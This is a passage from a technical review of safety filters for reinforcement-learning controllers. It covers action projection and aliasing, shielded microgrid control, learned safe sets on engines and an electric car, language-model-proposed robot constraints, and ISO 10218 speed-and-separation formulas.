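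The training data mattered about as much as the method. Subtracting a constant penalty for each intervention gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. Controllers trained this way outperformed the average unprotected controller. Recording the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement, especially with PPO, which is designed for training data from the current controller. Replacement usually changes the action more. A controller that proposes +1.5, for example, is much less likely to have produced the replacement command of −2 than the projected command of +0.74.

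Based on this experience, the team advises against projection unless an engineer already has a barrier function or predictive filter to build on. But their two tasks may favour replacement, because in both the target lies well inside the safe set, so a safe action far from the boundary usually helps with the task too. A cart that has to park close to the wall would lose time whenever the filter replaced a slightly excessive command with full braking.

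The best choice of substitute is also unsettled. In an earlier study of energy management that Krasowski and colleagues review, a fallback controller worked better than random safe actions. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces "proactive" forms of replacement and projection, which significantly reduced how often a fail-safe controller intervened. The paper also demonstrates the approach on a real six-joint robot arm with people nearby.

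### Action aliasing

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) later explained why projection did so poorly without a penalty. Projection turns many different proposals into the same executed action, which the paper calls *action aliasing*. For the cart at 10 m, proposals of +0.8, +1.5 and +2 all become +0.74. They lead to the same next state and reward, so the learner cannot tell from the outcome which proposal was closest to being safe.

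The consequences depend on where the engineer puts the filter during training. In one arrangement, the filter is part of the environment, so the learner sends out +1.5 and observes the result as if that were how the cart responds. In the other, the filter is the last layer of the controller, and the training algorithm calculates how a change in the proposed action would change the executed action.

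Many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. The controller then shifts its output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Suppose coasting (an action of 0) would earn the cart the most reward at 10 m, but the controller proposes +1.5. With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic gives the same value to every proposal from +0.74 to +2. The estimate has no slope in that range, so training does not push the controller's proposals towards 0.

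With the filter inside the controller, the critic evaluates only executed actions. At +0.74 its estimate does rise towards 0. But the algorithm calculates the effect of changing the proposal u as a product:

effect of changing u = (slope of the critic at the executed action) × (slope of the projection at u)

The projection's slope is 1 for proposals inside the safe range. For unsafe proposals it is 0, because a small change in the proposal leaves the executed action at +0.74, so the product is zero and the controller is stuck again. With two or more commands, the controller can still move along the edge of the safe set but not away from it, and at a corner it may not be able to move at all.

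Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements on four simulated tasks: a pendulum, a quadrotor, a point that must reach a goal between obstacles, and a building energy system that balances indoor temperature against electricity cost. They trained each controller seven times and evaluated every result on ten random seeds. With TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, the environment arrangement clearly did better on the quadrotor, navigation and energy tasks. The other arrangement did slightly better on the pendulum, but several of its training runs on the harder tasks never converged.

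The team's explanation is that a real critic always has some error, which can give its estimate a slope where it should be flat and so let the controller escape. The slope of the projection, by contrast, is always exactly zero.

The choice makes no difference for one class of algorithms, which includes A2C. A2C draws its actions at random from a distribution and makes those that turned out better than expected more likely. Its critic estimates only the value of states. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements produce identical updates under these conditions, and both gave the same returns in their tests.

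### Penalties that restore the slope

A penalty that grows with the size of the correction lets the learner distinguish between unsafe proposals. The usual formula is

penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With w = 1, the cart's controller loses about 1.58 for proposing +2, 0.57 for +1.5 and 0.003 for +0.8, so the reward rises as the proposal approaches the safe range. The constant penalty in the earlier benchmark is the same for every unsafe proposal, so the learner cannot tell from it how unsafe a proposal was. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often beat constant ones, and report that *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) confirmed this on a real quadrotor.

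When the filter is inside the controller, a penalty in the reward cannot fix the projection's zero slope. Earlier researchers added the squared correction directly to the quantity that the controller minimises. This pushes proposals to the edge of the safe set but no further, and it does not account for the later consequences of an unsafe proposal. Markgraf and colleagues instead train an additional critic that estimates all future penalties, so the controller can also learn to stay away from the edge.

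Both remedies improved the TD3 results on all four tasks. The additional critic worked better for the pendulum, the quadrotor and the energy system, and the simpler remedy for navigation, where the shortest route runs close to obstacles and the best safe action tends to be on the boundary. On every task, at least one remedy matched or beat the environment arrangement with a penalty. The remedies needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time because the algorithm has to differentiate through the projection at every update.

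The team tried four values of w between 0.1 and 2 and used the best one for each method in the main comparison. An engineer who cannot run that search may get worse results. On the pendulum, large penalties substantially reduced the performance of the environment arrangement. With A2C, every remedy slightly worsened the navigation results. The cart illustrates one possible reason. If +0.74 is the best command but the controller adds random variation to its output, roughly half of its proposals will exceed the limit and incur a penalty. The controller can avoid these penalties only by aiming lower, which means driving more slowly than safety requires.

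### When filtering costs no performance

Aliasing slows learning or leaves it stuck, but it does not necessarily limit the best performance a filtered controller could reach. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter, one that changes only unsafe actions, does not lower that best performance.

Let V_safe be the highest expected reward available to a controller that only ever takes safe actions, and V_filter the highest available to any controller working behind the filter. The reason they are equal can be given in two steps:

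1. A controller that takes only safe actions passes through the filter unchanged, so V_filter is at least V_safe.
2. Any controller behind the filter executes only safe actions, so V_filter is at most V_safe.

The theorem extends to near-optimal controllers: if a controller comes within ε of V_filter, the filter and controller together come within ε of V_safe. It also shows that a learning algorithm proven to converge on ordinary problems of this type still converges behind the filter, because the filtered machine is another environment with fixed rules.

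Every training run must start in the safe set, rewards must be bounded, the filter must be perfect, and neither the machine nor the filter may change over time. A floor that becomes wet halfway through training would violate the last condition. The perfect filter is the hardest condition to meet because it requires the largest safe set, which engineers can rarely compute. The cart's filter with the gentle backup controller permits at most −0.47 at 10 m, so the cart covers at most 3.77 m in the next second. With a perfect filter it could cover 4.37 m, and training cannot make up the difference.

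The filter also has to stay in place after training. A controller that proposes +2 in every state may be optimal with the filter, which reduces each proposal to the fastest safe command, but it drives the cart into the wall if the filter is removed.

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards. They recorded no violations during training, and the final controllers performed as well as or better than those trained without a filter. These results agree with the theorem but cannot establish it for other machines, because the algorithms that engineers use on continuous problems rarely find an optimal controller. Markgraf and colleagues make this point about their own similar theorem, which shows that their two arrangements have the same best achievable performance.

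Together, the two studies suggest two reasons a filtered controller might perform badly. If the verified set excludes good actions, the engineer needs a less cautious filter. If the set is adequate but training got stuck because of aliasing, a penalty may help.

### A remote microgrid

The benchmark tasks have few constraints, and most of them concern a single machine. An industrial system may have dozens of constraints that link several devices. Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues (2026), in *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids*, studied a simulated power system for a village not connected to the main grid. The system has a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel-burning generators. The learned controller has to minimise fuel use and battery wear, and supply has to meet demand at every step.

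The team's design divides the safety filter into units. Each unit covers one or more devices and the constraints that involve exactly those devices. One unit may contain another, but two units may not partly overlap, so if one constraint links a battery to a generator and another links that generator to a turbine, a single larger unit must contain all three devices.

Every unit holds a *digital twin*, a simulation of its part of the system that sensor readings keep up to date. When an action arrives from the unit above, the unit checks it against the twin, corrects it if necessary and passes it down. If demand is 320 kW and the turbine supplies 100 kW, the battery and generators have to provide the other 220 kW between them, even if the learned controller proposed a different division of the load. The constraints come from industrial requirements. The authors, some of whom work at the research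 institute of the utility Hydro-Québec, wrote rules that enforce these constraints and that system experts can read and audit.

The permitted actions change with demand and wind, neither of which the controller can influence. The simulation used a year of measurements from remote microgrids. Demand averaged 320 kW and ranged from 180 to 540 kW, while available wind power averaged 272 kW and ranged from 0 to 400 kW. On average, the wind could have covered 85% of demand, but the power was often not available when it was needed. The controller also received forecasts for the next seven and a half hours, with realistic errors.

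The shielded controller cut fuel consumption by 24% without increasing battery wear, met every constraint, and outperformed the rules that the industry currently uses. The team also trained a controller with the same algorithm, SAC, but replaced the shield with adjustable penalties for violations. This version reduced violations but operated more conservatively and burned more fuel than the shielded one. Here the hard limits gave better safety and performance than the penalties because the learner did not have to weigh fuel against violations.

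The demand and wind figures are real, but the turbine, battery and generators are simulated. The guarantee depends on accurate digital twins and correct rules. In the experiment, the twins received the exact state of the devices, which Nekoei and colleagues consider realistic because such equipment can have precise sensors. Even with perfect sensors, a twin's predictions can be wrong, as with the cart's worn brakes. The 24% figure is good evidence that a learner can work well within many linked limits, but a village would still need to test its own equipment before relying on those limits.

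### A laboratory rig

Real machines differ from their models in ways that a simulation can leave out. Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, trained a controller on a laboratory rig that rotates or travels in only one direction. Their filter had to work during training as well as afterwards, because exceeding a mechanical limit could damage the rig.

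Before training, the team used a mathematical model of the rig and a planning method similar to a predictive safety filter to compute a *feasible state-action space*. It contains every combination of a state and a command from which the rig can still stay within its limits. During training and use, the filter projects each proposed command onto the part of this space for the current state. For the cart, the space would have three dimensions: distance, speed and acceleration. At 10 m and 4 m/s, the filter would look up the allowed acceleration range, −2 to +0.74, without planning.

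Schäfer and colleagues plan in advance because planning during operation often takes too long for machines that need frequent new commands. This requires a larger table. With 100 grid points per variable, the table must cover a million combinations of state and command, rather than just the cart's 10,000 states.

The team reports that the learner explored successfully and settled on a stable controller on the physical rig. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, since the real rig need not follow the equations behind the table. But a laboratory rig with one moving axis is about as easy to model as real machines get, and people don't have to share its space as they do with a warehouse cart.

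*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Experiment Design in Parameter Identification of Mechatronic Systems* (2026) describes experiments with a similar device, the Quanser Aero 2, a small seesaw with a rotor at each end. Its manufacturer specifies a maximum tilt of 45 degrees either way, and the motors accept up to 24 volts in either direction. To protect the hardware, the researchers capped their conventional test signals at 7.2 volts, or 30% of the available range. The same cap applies in every state, so the allowed voltages form a specified set in Walter and colleagues' sense.

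The researchers penalized unsafe tilts in the reward used to train their controllers. During training, they also varied the simulated device's physical parameters by up to 30% in either direction to prepare the controllers for differences between the simulated and real devices. A table of safe commands would also have to allow for these differences.

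## Experiments in which the safe set is learned or updated

In the experiments described so far, engineers fixed the safe set before training began. This works only if they have a model of the machine that stays accurate as parts wear and conditions change. Otherwise, at least part of the set has to come from data. Engineers can learn the machine's dynamics, meaning how its state responds to commands, and compute the set from them. They can also measure or learn the set's boundary directly. Or they can learn the constraints themselves, which changes what counts as a failure.

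### Learning the dynamics with a Gaussian process

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that predicts an unknown quantity and gives each prediction an error band. The engineer supplies a typical value for the quantity, how much it may differ from that value, the noise in each measurement, and a rule for how closely the quantity's values match under similar conditions. Measurements then shift the prediction and narrow the band, especially under conditions close to those measured.

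Suppose nobody has measured the cart's brakes or knows how much its load affects them. The engineer starts by assuming a braking rate of 1.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.25, so a band of two standard deviations either way runs from 1.0 to 2.0. Brake tests with the empty cart, each with a measurement error of about 0.1, then all give a reading of 1.8. After n tests, the prediction for any load is

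mean = 1.5 + 0.0625ρ × (1.8 − 1.5) / (0.0625 + 0.01/n)

variance = 0.0625 − (0.0625ρ)² / (0.0625 + 0.01/n)

0.0625 and 0.01 are the squares of 0.25 and 0.1, and ρ is the assumed correlation between braking with that load and braking when empty. The safety filter uses the lower edge of the band, a cautious estimate, as the braking rate b in the cart's inequality. For the empty cart, this edge rises from 1.0 to 1.57 after one test and to 1.69 after four. The table gives the highest acceleration the filter then permits at 10 m and 4 m/s.

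| Load | ρ | No tests (m/s²) | One test (m/s²) | Four tests (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | −0.47 | +0.29 | +0.42 |
| 50 kg | 0.9 | −0.47 | +0.16 | +0.24 |
| 200 kg | 0.1 | −0.47 | −0.43 | −0.42 |

The verified safe action set grows as the band narrows, even though the brakes don't change. If the empty cart really brakes at 1.8 m/s², its true limit is +0.54, and further tests would bring the filter's limit closer to that value. The tests provide little information about a 200 kg load, because the engineer assumed that the cart behaves quite differently with so much weight.

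Safe-exploration researchers in 2016 and 2017 repeated this calculation as the machine collected data. The machine starts in a small set of states that engineers already trust, collects data there, and moves into new states only once the data have narrowed the band enough to show that they are safe. The idea has remained popular. Schoellig and colleagues count 182 papers in a series of conference sessions on learning-based control that began in 2016. They list Gaussian processes among the recurring themes, often combined with predictive control, reachability or barrier functions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) applies Gaussian processes to shielding.

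The resulting guarantee is usually probabilistic. Even if all the engineer's assumptions are right, there is about a 2% chance that the cart's braking falls below the lower edge of its band. Schoellig and colleagues list the assumptions behind such bands, including a suitable prior and independent measurement errors. A sensor that always reads 0.2 too high violates the second assumption, and repeating the test narrows the band without making it more accurate.

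Gaussian processes also become slow with large amounts of data, since the standard calculation takes about eight times as long when the number of measurements doubles. Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification, a method by Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), replaces them with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, and adds a predictive filter that keeps a band of possible trajectories within the constraints. The method needs only data recorded from an existing safe controller. It led to significantly fewer violations than comparable reinforcement-learning methods, but did not rule them out.

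### Expanding a safe range on an electric car

In *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system*, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2026) expanded a safe range step by step on a real electric car. The car stood on rollers in a climate chamber while its heat pump cooled the cabin. The learned controller chose a setpoint for subcooling, the number of degrees the refrigerant is below its condensation temperature after releasing its heat. More subcooling improves cooling up to a point, but also raises the pressure after the compressor, which must stay below a limit.

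The program used a Gaussian process to predict the efficiency of untried setpoints and decide which to try. To stay safe, it used a *reciprocal barrier function*, a number that rises steeply as the pressure approaches the cap. The program took smaller steps as this number rose. The team had introduced the method a year earlier in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* (2025).

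In the first trial, at 35°C and with a cap of 1,900 kPa, the program started from 15 degrees of subcooling, which earlier data had shown to be safe. It tried 12 and 18 degrees, measured a higher barrier value at 18, and provisionally set its safe range at 3 to 18 degrees. After seven setpoints, it settled on 14.8 degrees. In the second trial, the researchers raised the cap to 2,100 kPa, and the program also tried 18.7 degrees. The third trial used hotter, more humid air and a cap of 2,300 kPa. The pressure stayed below the cap in all three trials, and efficiency came within 2% of the best possible value. The team estimates that the method cuts total calibration time by 69%.

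These trials did not test the boundary very hard. A separate sweep through the setpoints showed that the pressure would have reached the cap at 21.2 degrees in the first trial and 25.3 in the second. The most efficient setpoint in both was 14.4 degrees, so optimizing for efficiency was unlikely to bring the program near either limit. The sweep, which included setpoints that pushed the pressure above the cap, also supplied parameters for the Gaussian process, and a car without such data would need another source for them. The experiment covered only steady operation, and the car's existing safety software still enforced two other limits that protect the compressor.

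### Learned barrier functions and how to check them

A *learned barrier function* replaces the formula h with a neural network or another function that a computer fits to data. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, fit a function of the state and the action together, so the filter can judge a command without a model that predicts the next state. Written so that positive values mean safe, one of their rules is

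Q(s, a) = min { g(s), max over a′ of Q(next state, a′) }

This is the reachability value V when the machine takes action a first, where g is again the current margin and a′ is the next action. Training requires only records of states, actions and the resulting states. For the cart at 10 m and 4 m/s on a dry floor, the correct value is 2 m for coasting and −0.75 m for accelerating at 1 m/s², so the filter would allow coasting and reject that acceleration.

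The fitted values will be slightly wrong. If the engineer knows that the error never exceeds 0.5 m, the filter can require an estimate of at least 0.5 m, which excludes every unsafe action. Where the estimates are exact, this lowers the cart's limit from +0.74 to +0.57. Near the edge of the safe set, however, the stricter test might reject even full braking and leave no permitted command. He and colleagues therefore combine tighter constraints with a relaxed barrier condition, and prove that a permitted action always remains as long as the error stays within its bound. This proof covers the version that learns from an expert controller known to be safe. If reinforcement learning must learn Q on its own, the error may have no bound and the guarantee no longer applies. The team tested the approach in vehicle simulations.

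Engineers can also check a barrier function by sampling many states, as Kim, Sharpless and colleagues did for their three vehicles, or by algebra. *Barrier Certified Safety Learning Control* (2022) uses sum-of-squares programming, which tries to write a polynomial as a sum of squares. Such a sum can never be negative, so a successful search proves an inequality for every state in a region, including unsampled ones. The method suits systems described by polynomials of modest size, which excludes most large neural networks.

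*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) instead learns the smallest total disturbance that would cause a failure while a fallback controller is in charge. For the cart under full braking on the dry floor, this is how much speed pushes from behind would have to add to make it hit the wall. If the cart is 10 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, that is about 2.3 m/s. A cart parked 1.35 m from the wall can withstand the same total push, but a filter based on remaining distance would treat it as much closer to danger, because the moving cart would stop with 6 m to spare.

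So and colleagues tested their filter on a four-legged robot walking between waypoints while a small drone repeatedly turned towards it. In training, the simulated drone had always flown straight at constant speed. The new filter had the best safety rate of the methods compared and brought the robot closest to its final waypoint. In simulated crowds, a filter that assumed a fixed maximum disturbance at every moment gave too little protection when that maximum was small and restricted the robot too much when it was large. The researchers prove their guarantee for the exact function and acknowledge that it does not automatically extend to the learned approximation. The robot trials are evidence that the approximation was good enough for one drone and one route.

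### Measuring the limits of an engine

Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, measured a safety boundary directly on a single-cylinder test engine. The engine uses *homogeneous charge compression ignition* (HCCI), in which a mixture of fuel, air and trapped exhaust gas ignites by itself under compression. Combustion that is too abrupt can damage the engine, and combustion that is too weak causes misfires. The exhaust trapped from one cycle also affects the next, so which commands are safe depends on recent cycles.

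The team limited the pressure rise to 5 bar per degree of crankshaft rotation, the same limit that *Nonlinear Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Generative Uncertainty* (2026) uses for this type of engine. They did not know in advance which commands would exceed it. The controller adjusts three quantities in every cycle: the valve timing that traps exhaust gas, the gasoline injection and the ethanol injection. Before any learning, a measurement program started from commands known to be safe and moved outwards in preset directions until the engine exceeded the pressure limit or misfired. Because combustion varies randomly, the program averaged the distances at which violations occurred, with separate averages for different combustion states. This took 68,000 engine cycles. The program had to cross the boundary to find it, which was acceptable only because the team set the limits conservatively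 enough for small violations to be harmless.

During training, a nearest-neighbour filter checked each proposed command. It found the measured directions closest to the command's direction and averaged their limits, giving more weight to closer directions and to limits based on more violations. Suppose this average is 0.65, on a scale where 1 is the end of the actuator's range. The filter adds a tolerance of 0.15, so it pulls a command proposed at 1.0 back to 0.80 in the same direction. The team chose the size of the tolerance by experiment. The tolerance deliberately lets the controller commit small violations so that it can learn from them.

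In one combustion state, 88.5% of the controller's proposals were outside the permitted range after 2,000 training cycles. This fell to 53.2% after 12,500 cycles and 12.9% after 27,000, as a penalty on rejected proposals took effect. Training took about two hours. In a later comparison, the learned controller exceeded the pressure limit in 19 cycles, by an average of 0.61 bar per degree, while an existing neural-network controller exceeded it in 330 cycles, by an average of 1.18 bar per degree. The learned controller was also slightly more efficient, but followed the requested load less accurately.

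The drop from 330 to 19 cannot be attributed to the filter alone, because the new controller also had a reward that penalised high pressure. The older controller had no way to take the pressure limit into account. To separate the two effects, the team would have had to train a controller on the real engine with the penalty but without the filter, and they built the filter to avoid the risk of such training.

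Bedei and colleagues then asked the controller to get half of the engine's energy from ethanol. This required commands outside the measured region, where the filter had no limits to interpolate, so they switched it off and no verified set protected the engine while the controller explored. They relied instead on the existing safe controller, smaller random variations and slow updates. In test runs before, during and after this phase, violations fell from 159 to 64 and then to 4.

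A program can avoid some of these measurements if it can predict the pressure. *Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2025) did this for a related engine type and found the best fuel settings within 60 seconds without exceeding any limit, though only in simulation.

### Constraints proposed by a language model

So far, people have written the constraints, such as a wall, a pressure cap or a limit on the rate of pressure rise. In a home or workshop, the list of sensible rules is too long to write by hand. For example, a robot arm may carry a dry sponge over a laptop but should not carry a cup of water there, even though neither movement causes a collision.

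In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), Brunke, Zhang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to propose such rules. Vision software first built a three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 images and labelled the objects in it. For each object, the researchers then asked GPT-4o where the robot must not move the item it was holding (for example, above a laptop), whether it should be extra cautious nearby, and whether it could tilt the held item. They asked the question about positions several times and took the majority answer.

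The system turns each forbidden position into a region of space. For the laptop, it extends the measured shape upwards beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth surface around it. A barrier filter then keeps the robot's hand out of that region, checking commands 45 times a second. A request for caution makes the filter slow the hand down earlier, as a smaller γ does for the cart. The rule against tilting is a soft constraint, which penalises rotation but does not forbid it.

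The team compared the proposed rules with a set of more than 50 correct ones. When asked for all the rules at once, GPT-4o found 78% of the correct rules, but only 29% of its proposals were right. Asking separate questions raised these figures to 99% and 60%. Four in ten proposed rules were therefore unnecessary, which restricts the robot but does no harm. Missed rules are more serious. If a cluttered room needs 20 rules and the model has an independent 1% chance of missing each, the chance of missing at least one is about 18%. The researchers adjusted their questions until the results on this test set were good enough, so accuracy in new settings could be lower. Newer models might do better.

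A person then steered a real robot arm through 40 runs for each of three filter settings. With the full filter, the arm never violated a constraint. With no filter, it was in violation for up to 70% of the time on average, depending on the scene and the object. With a filter that only prevented collisions, it was in violation for up to 65% of the time. These percentages measure how well the filter enforces the rules it receives, and they exclude dangers for which the language model proposed no rule.

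The team also tested the filter with learned controllers in a kitchen, where it stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. Only the robot moved objects in these scenes. If someone put a phone on the table after the mapping, the system would need a new map and new rules before it could keep water away from the phone.

### Should a safe set update itself?

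A fixed set has to allow for the worst conditions the engineer expects, so it leaves some of the machine's capacity unused in ordinary ones. For example, the untested cart has to brake at 10 m even though its brakes are good enough for it to speed up. Versmissen, Vlaswinkel and Willems (2026) write that calibration time rises sharply if engine makers map every operating condition and fuel in advance. They see online learning as a way to adapt engines to actual conditions.

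A fixed set can also become unsafe as a machine ages, as it did for the cart with worn brakes. If the empty cart's braking rate falls from 1.8 to 1.5 m/s² after the four tests, a filter that still assumes 1.69 will again allow too much acceleration.

But updating the set may not solve this problem. If the engineer tests the worn brakes and measures 1.5, a Gaussian process that gives all tests equal weight averages the new result with the old ones. The lower edge of its band falls only to 1.64, which is still too high, and the band becomes narrower. If every further test also measures 1.5, it takes 32 tests of the worn brakes before the lower edge drops below the true value. A drifting sensor that overstates braking would be worse, because the set would grow while the brakes stayed the same or deteriorated.

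One safeguard is to check whether each new reading fits the band. Before the first test of the worn brakes, the model predicts a reading of 1.79 with a standard deviation of 0.11, including measurement error. A reading of 1.5 is 2.6 standard deviations below that. The filter could treat this as a sign that the machine has changed, discard the old tests and return to the original band of 1.0 to 2.0. This works for sudden changes, but if a sensor drifts slowly enough, no single reading may be far enough from the prediction to trigger the check.

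Engineers could also let the set shrink automatically but never grow. A faulty sensor could then make the cart too cautious but could not let it go faster. However, a single wet day or noisy reading would restrict the cart permanently. Shrinking the set during operation also carries some risk. If the assumed braking rate drops from 1.69 to 1.0 when the cart is 7 m from the wall at 4 m/s, the filter has no permitted command and needs a fallback. In the cornering tests by Sahin and colleagues, assuming too little grip sometimes pushed the car off the track.

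Eventually the set has to grow again, and a person can approve each enlargement. The heat-pump trials partly worked this way, since the program moved freely below the pressure cap but only the researchers could raise the cap. Bedei and colleagues likewise fixed their engine's limits before training. They would like to learn the limits during training to save test time, but warn that this would change the environment while the controller is learning. Oh and colleagues' theorem that a perfect filter does not reduce performance also requires the filter to stay the same.

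None of these experiments compares automatic enlargement of the safe set with enlargement that a human approves, so they do not show which is safer. Approval adds little if the reviewer sees only the data the machine used. For the cart, a reviewer could check a few stopping distances with a tape measure, which would reveal a fault in the cart's sensors before the filter allowed higher speeds.

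## Laboratory tests against a standard: robots working near people

ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), supplies much of the calculation behind the safe action set for a robot arm working near people. It includes a formula for the distance the arm must keep from a person, which engineers can turn into a limit on the arm's speed. The formula has to allow for the fact that a person, unlike the wall in the cart example, may walk towards the arm while it brakes, and nobody can predict exactly what they will do next.

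### Keeping a distance or limiting the force

*Speed and separation monitoring* slows the robot as a person approaches and stops it before they can touch. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps the force and pressure below set limits. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that the standard separates two kinds of contact. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot clamps a body part that cannot move away, such as a hand against a table. In *transient* contact, it hits a part that can move away. The standard lists limits for both kinds in 29 body regions, based on pain thresholds.

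The permitted speed depends mainly on distance under the first method. Under the second, it depends on the mass of the moving parts, the contact area and the part of the body the robot might hit. Hartmann and colleagues expect that distance monitoring or an ordinary fence will often remain the better choice for fast work.

### The 2025 edition and who sets each number

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 mentioned both methods but gave few details. In 2016, ISO published the distance formula and the contact limits in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. According to ISO (2025), the new edition of Part 2, which covers the installation of robots, includes most of that document. Hartmann and colleagues found that the distance formula is now binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. The contact limits are unchanged and still formally guidance, but the main text refers to them and requires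 force and pressure measurements.

The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO reasons that only a complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, can be suitable for work near people. The same arm may be acceptable with a soft gripper but not with a blade.

An ISO committee writes the formula and the contact limits, and the robot's maker provides its stopping performance. Makers must measure stopping times and distances at 33, 66 and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach, unless a safety function caps these times and distances. The *integrator*, the company that installs the robot in its cell (the robot's workplace, with its tools and other equipment), assesses the risks and sets the parameters. This assessment must now consider 22 kinds of task instead of 10, ranging from commissioning to disposal. The integrator must also protect the safety settings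 against unauthorised changes and tell the user which stopping distances the settings are based on.

The integrator's choices can affect the required distance as much as the formula does. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates this distance for a small robot arm. The researchers took the stopping time, 0.15 seconds, from the maker's datasheet and added a controller reaction time of 0.08 seconds. Because the workspace was small, they assumed that a person would approach at no more than 0.8 m/s. With allowances for the robot's movement before it brakes, for a hand entering the area undetected and for measurement errors, the required distance is about 0.33 m plus the robot's braking distance. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the 0.33 m would become about 0.51 m.

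### From distance to permitted speed

Suppose an arm is d metres from a person and moves towards them at v metres per second. The person walks towards the arm at v_h. The arm keeps its speed for a reaction time T, then brakes at a constant rate a, and at least C metres must remain between them when it stops. The distance has to cover four things:

- the arm's movement during the reaction time, vT
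- its braking distance, v²/(2a)
- the person's movement until the arm stops, v_h(T + v/a)
- the required clearance, C

Setting the sum equal to d and solving for v gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² − 2a(C − d)) − aT − v_h

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with C = 0.25 m, T = 0.15 s, a = 2.5 m/s² and v_h = 1.6 m/s. This v_h is the worst-case walking speed in another standard, ISO 13855, as Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues note in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026). With these values, the arm may approach a person at up to 1.41 m/s from 2 m away and 0.56 m/s from 1 m away. At 0.49 m it must not approach at all, because the person could cover 0.24 m during the reaction time, leaving only the 0.25 m clearance.

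At 2 m, the person's movement takes up 1.14 m of the distance, and the arm needs 0.61 m to react and brake. The table gives the permitted speed when one assumption changes.

| Distance | Parma's values | Reaction time 0.30 s | Braking 1.25 m/s² | Person certain to stand still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.41 m/s | 1.10 m/s | 0.85 m/s | 2.61 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.27 m/s | 0.33 m/s | 1.60 m/s |
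| 0.49 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 m/s |

These speeds form a safe action set of the shielding type, with full braking as the backup controller. The set changes continuously with the person's distance. A heavier load can also shrink the set by making braking less effective, but the integrator has to allow for that in the settings. The last column shows how much slower the robot must move because the person might start walking at any moment.

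### Predicting the person's movement

Parma and colleagues tried to recover some of that speed by measuring how the person moves. Their barrier function is

h = d_min − C

where d_min is the smallest distance the arm and the person would reach if the arm braked now, after its reaction time. The calculation uses the person's current speed and acceleration, and assumes that the acceleration stays constant until the arm stops. It also checks whether the closest approach comes before the end of the stop, which can happen if the person is already moving away.

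Suppose the arm approaches at 1 m/s and the person stands still 1 m away. The ordinary formula allows only 0.56 m/s. But the arm can stop within 0.35 m, so the predicted minimum distance is 0.65 m and h is +0.40 m. The filter accepts this state because it detects no movement of the person toward the arm.

At the team's setting, the constraint lets h shrink by at most about 2% between checks, which run 500 times a second. The controller applies the constraint to pairs of points on the arm and the person's body, so a hand reaching forward can slow the robot even if the person's feet do not move.

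The team built two controllers around this constraint. The first is a plain safety filter, which picks the permitted acceleration closest to the one that would follow the planned path. It can push the arm far off that path to avoid someone. The second can also slow the arm's progress along the path, and it limits how far each joint may stray from its planned position. The published limit for the first two joints is 4.43 radians, about 70% of a full turn, and the limits for the other joints are two or four times as large. Unless the unit is a misprint, these limits hardly restrict the arm, and the controller's penalties for leaving the path must be mainly what keeps the arm close to it.

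The baseline was a standard industrial method that uses the ordinary speed formula. It slows or stops the arm but always keeps it on its path. All three controllers moved a simulated arm around the same pick-and-place route for 15,000 seconds (about four hours) while the simulation replayed recorded human movements.

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Mean path error |
|---|---|---|---|
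| Baseline | 41 | 100% | not compared |
| Plain filter | 994 | 62.91% | 3.84 cm |
| Filter with adjustable progress | 789 | 92.91% | 1.43 cm |

The plain filter completed the most laps but missed more than a third of its waypoints, which matters because a pick-and-place robot has to reach the part. Multiplying laps by the share of waypoints reached gives the equivalent of about 733 complete laps for the second controller and 625 for the plain filter. The second controller therefore did more useful work, and it also stayed closer to the path.

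The difference from the baseline is harder to interpret because the new controllers predict the person's movement and can also steer around them, while the baseline can do neither. A fourth controller that predicted movement but had to stay on the path would have shown how much each change contributed. The recorded person also seems to have been close to the arm for much of the time, since the baseline needed about six minutes per lap and the second controller 19 seconds. The gain would be much smaller in a cell that people rarely enter. A recording also doesn't react to the robot, whereas a real person might step back when an arm swerves.

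The baseline's two speed figures are also inconsistent. The team reports that the baseline averaged 15% of planned speed, but it completed only about 4% as many laps as the plain filter and 5% as many as the second controller. It was nearly unusable in this test by either figure.

### When no safe command exists

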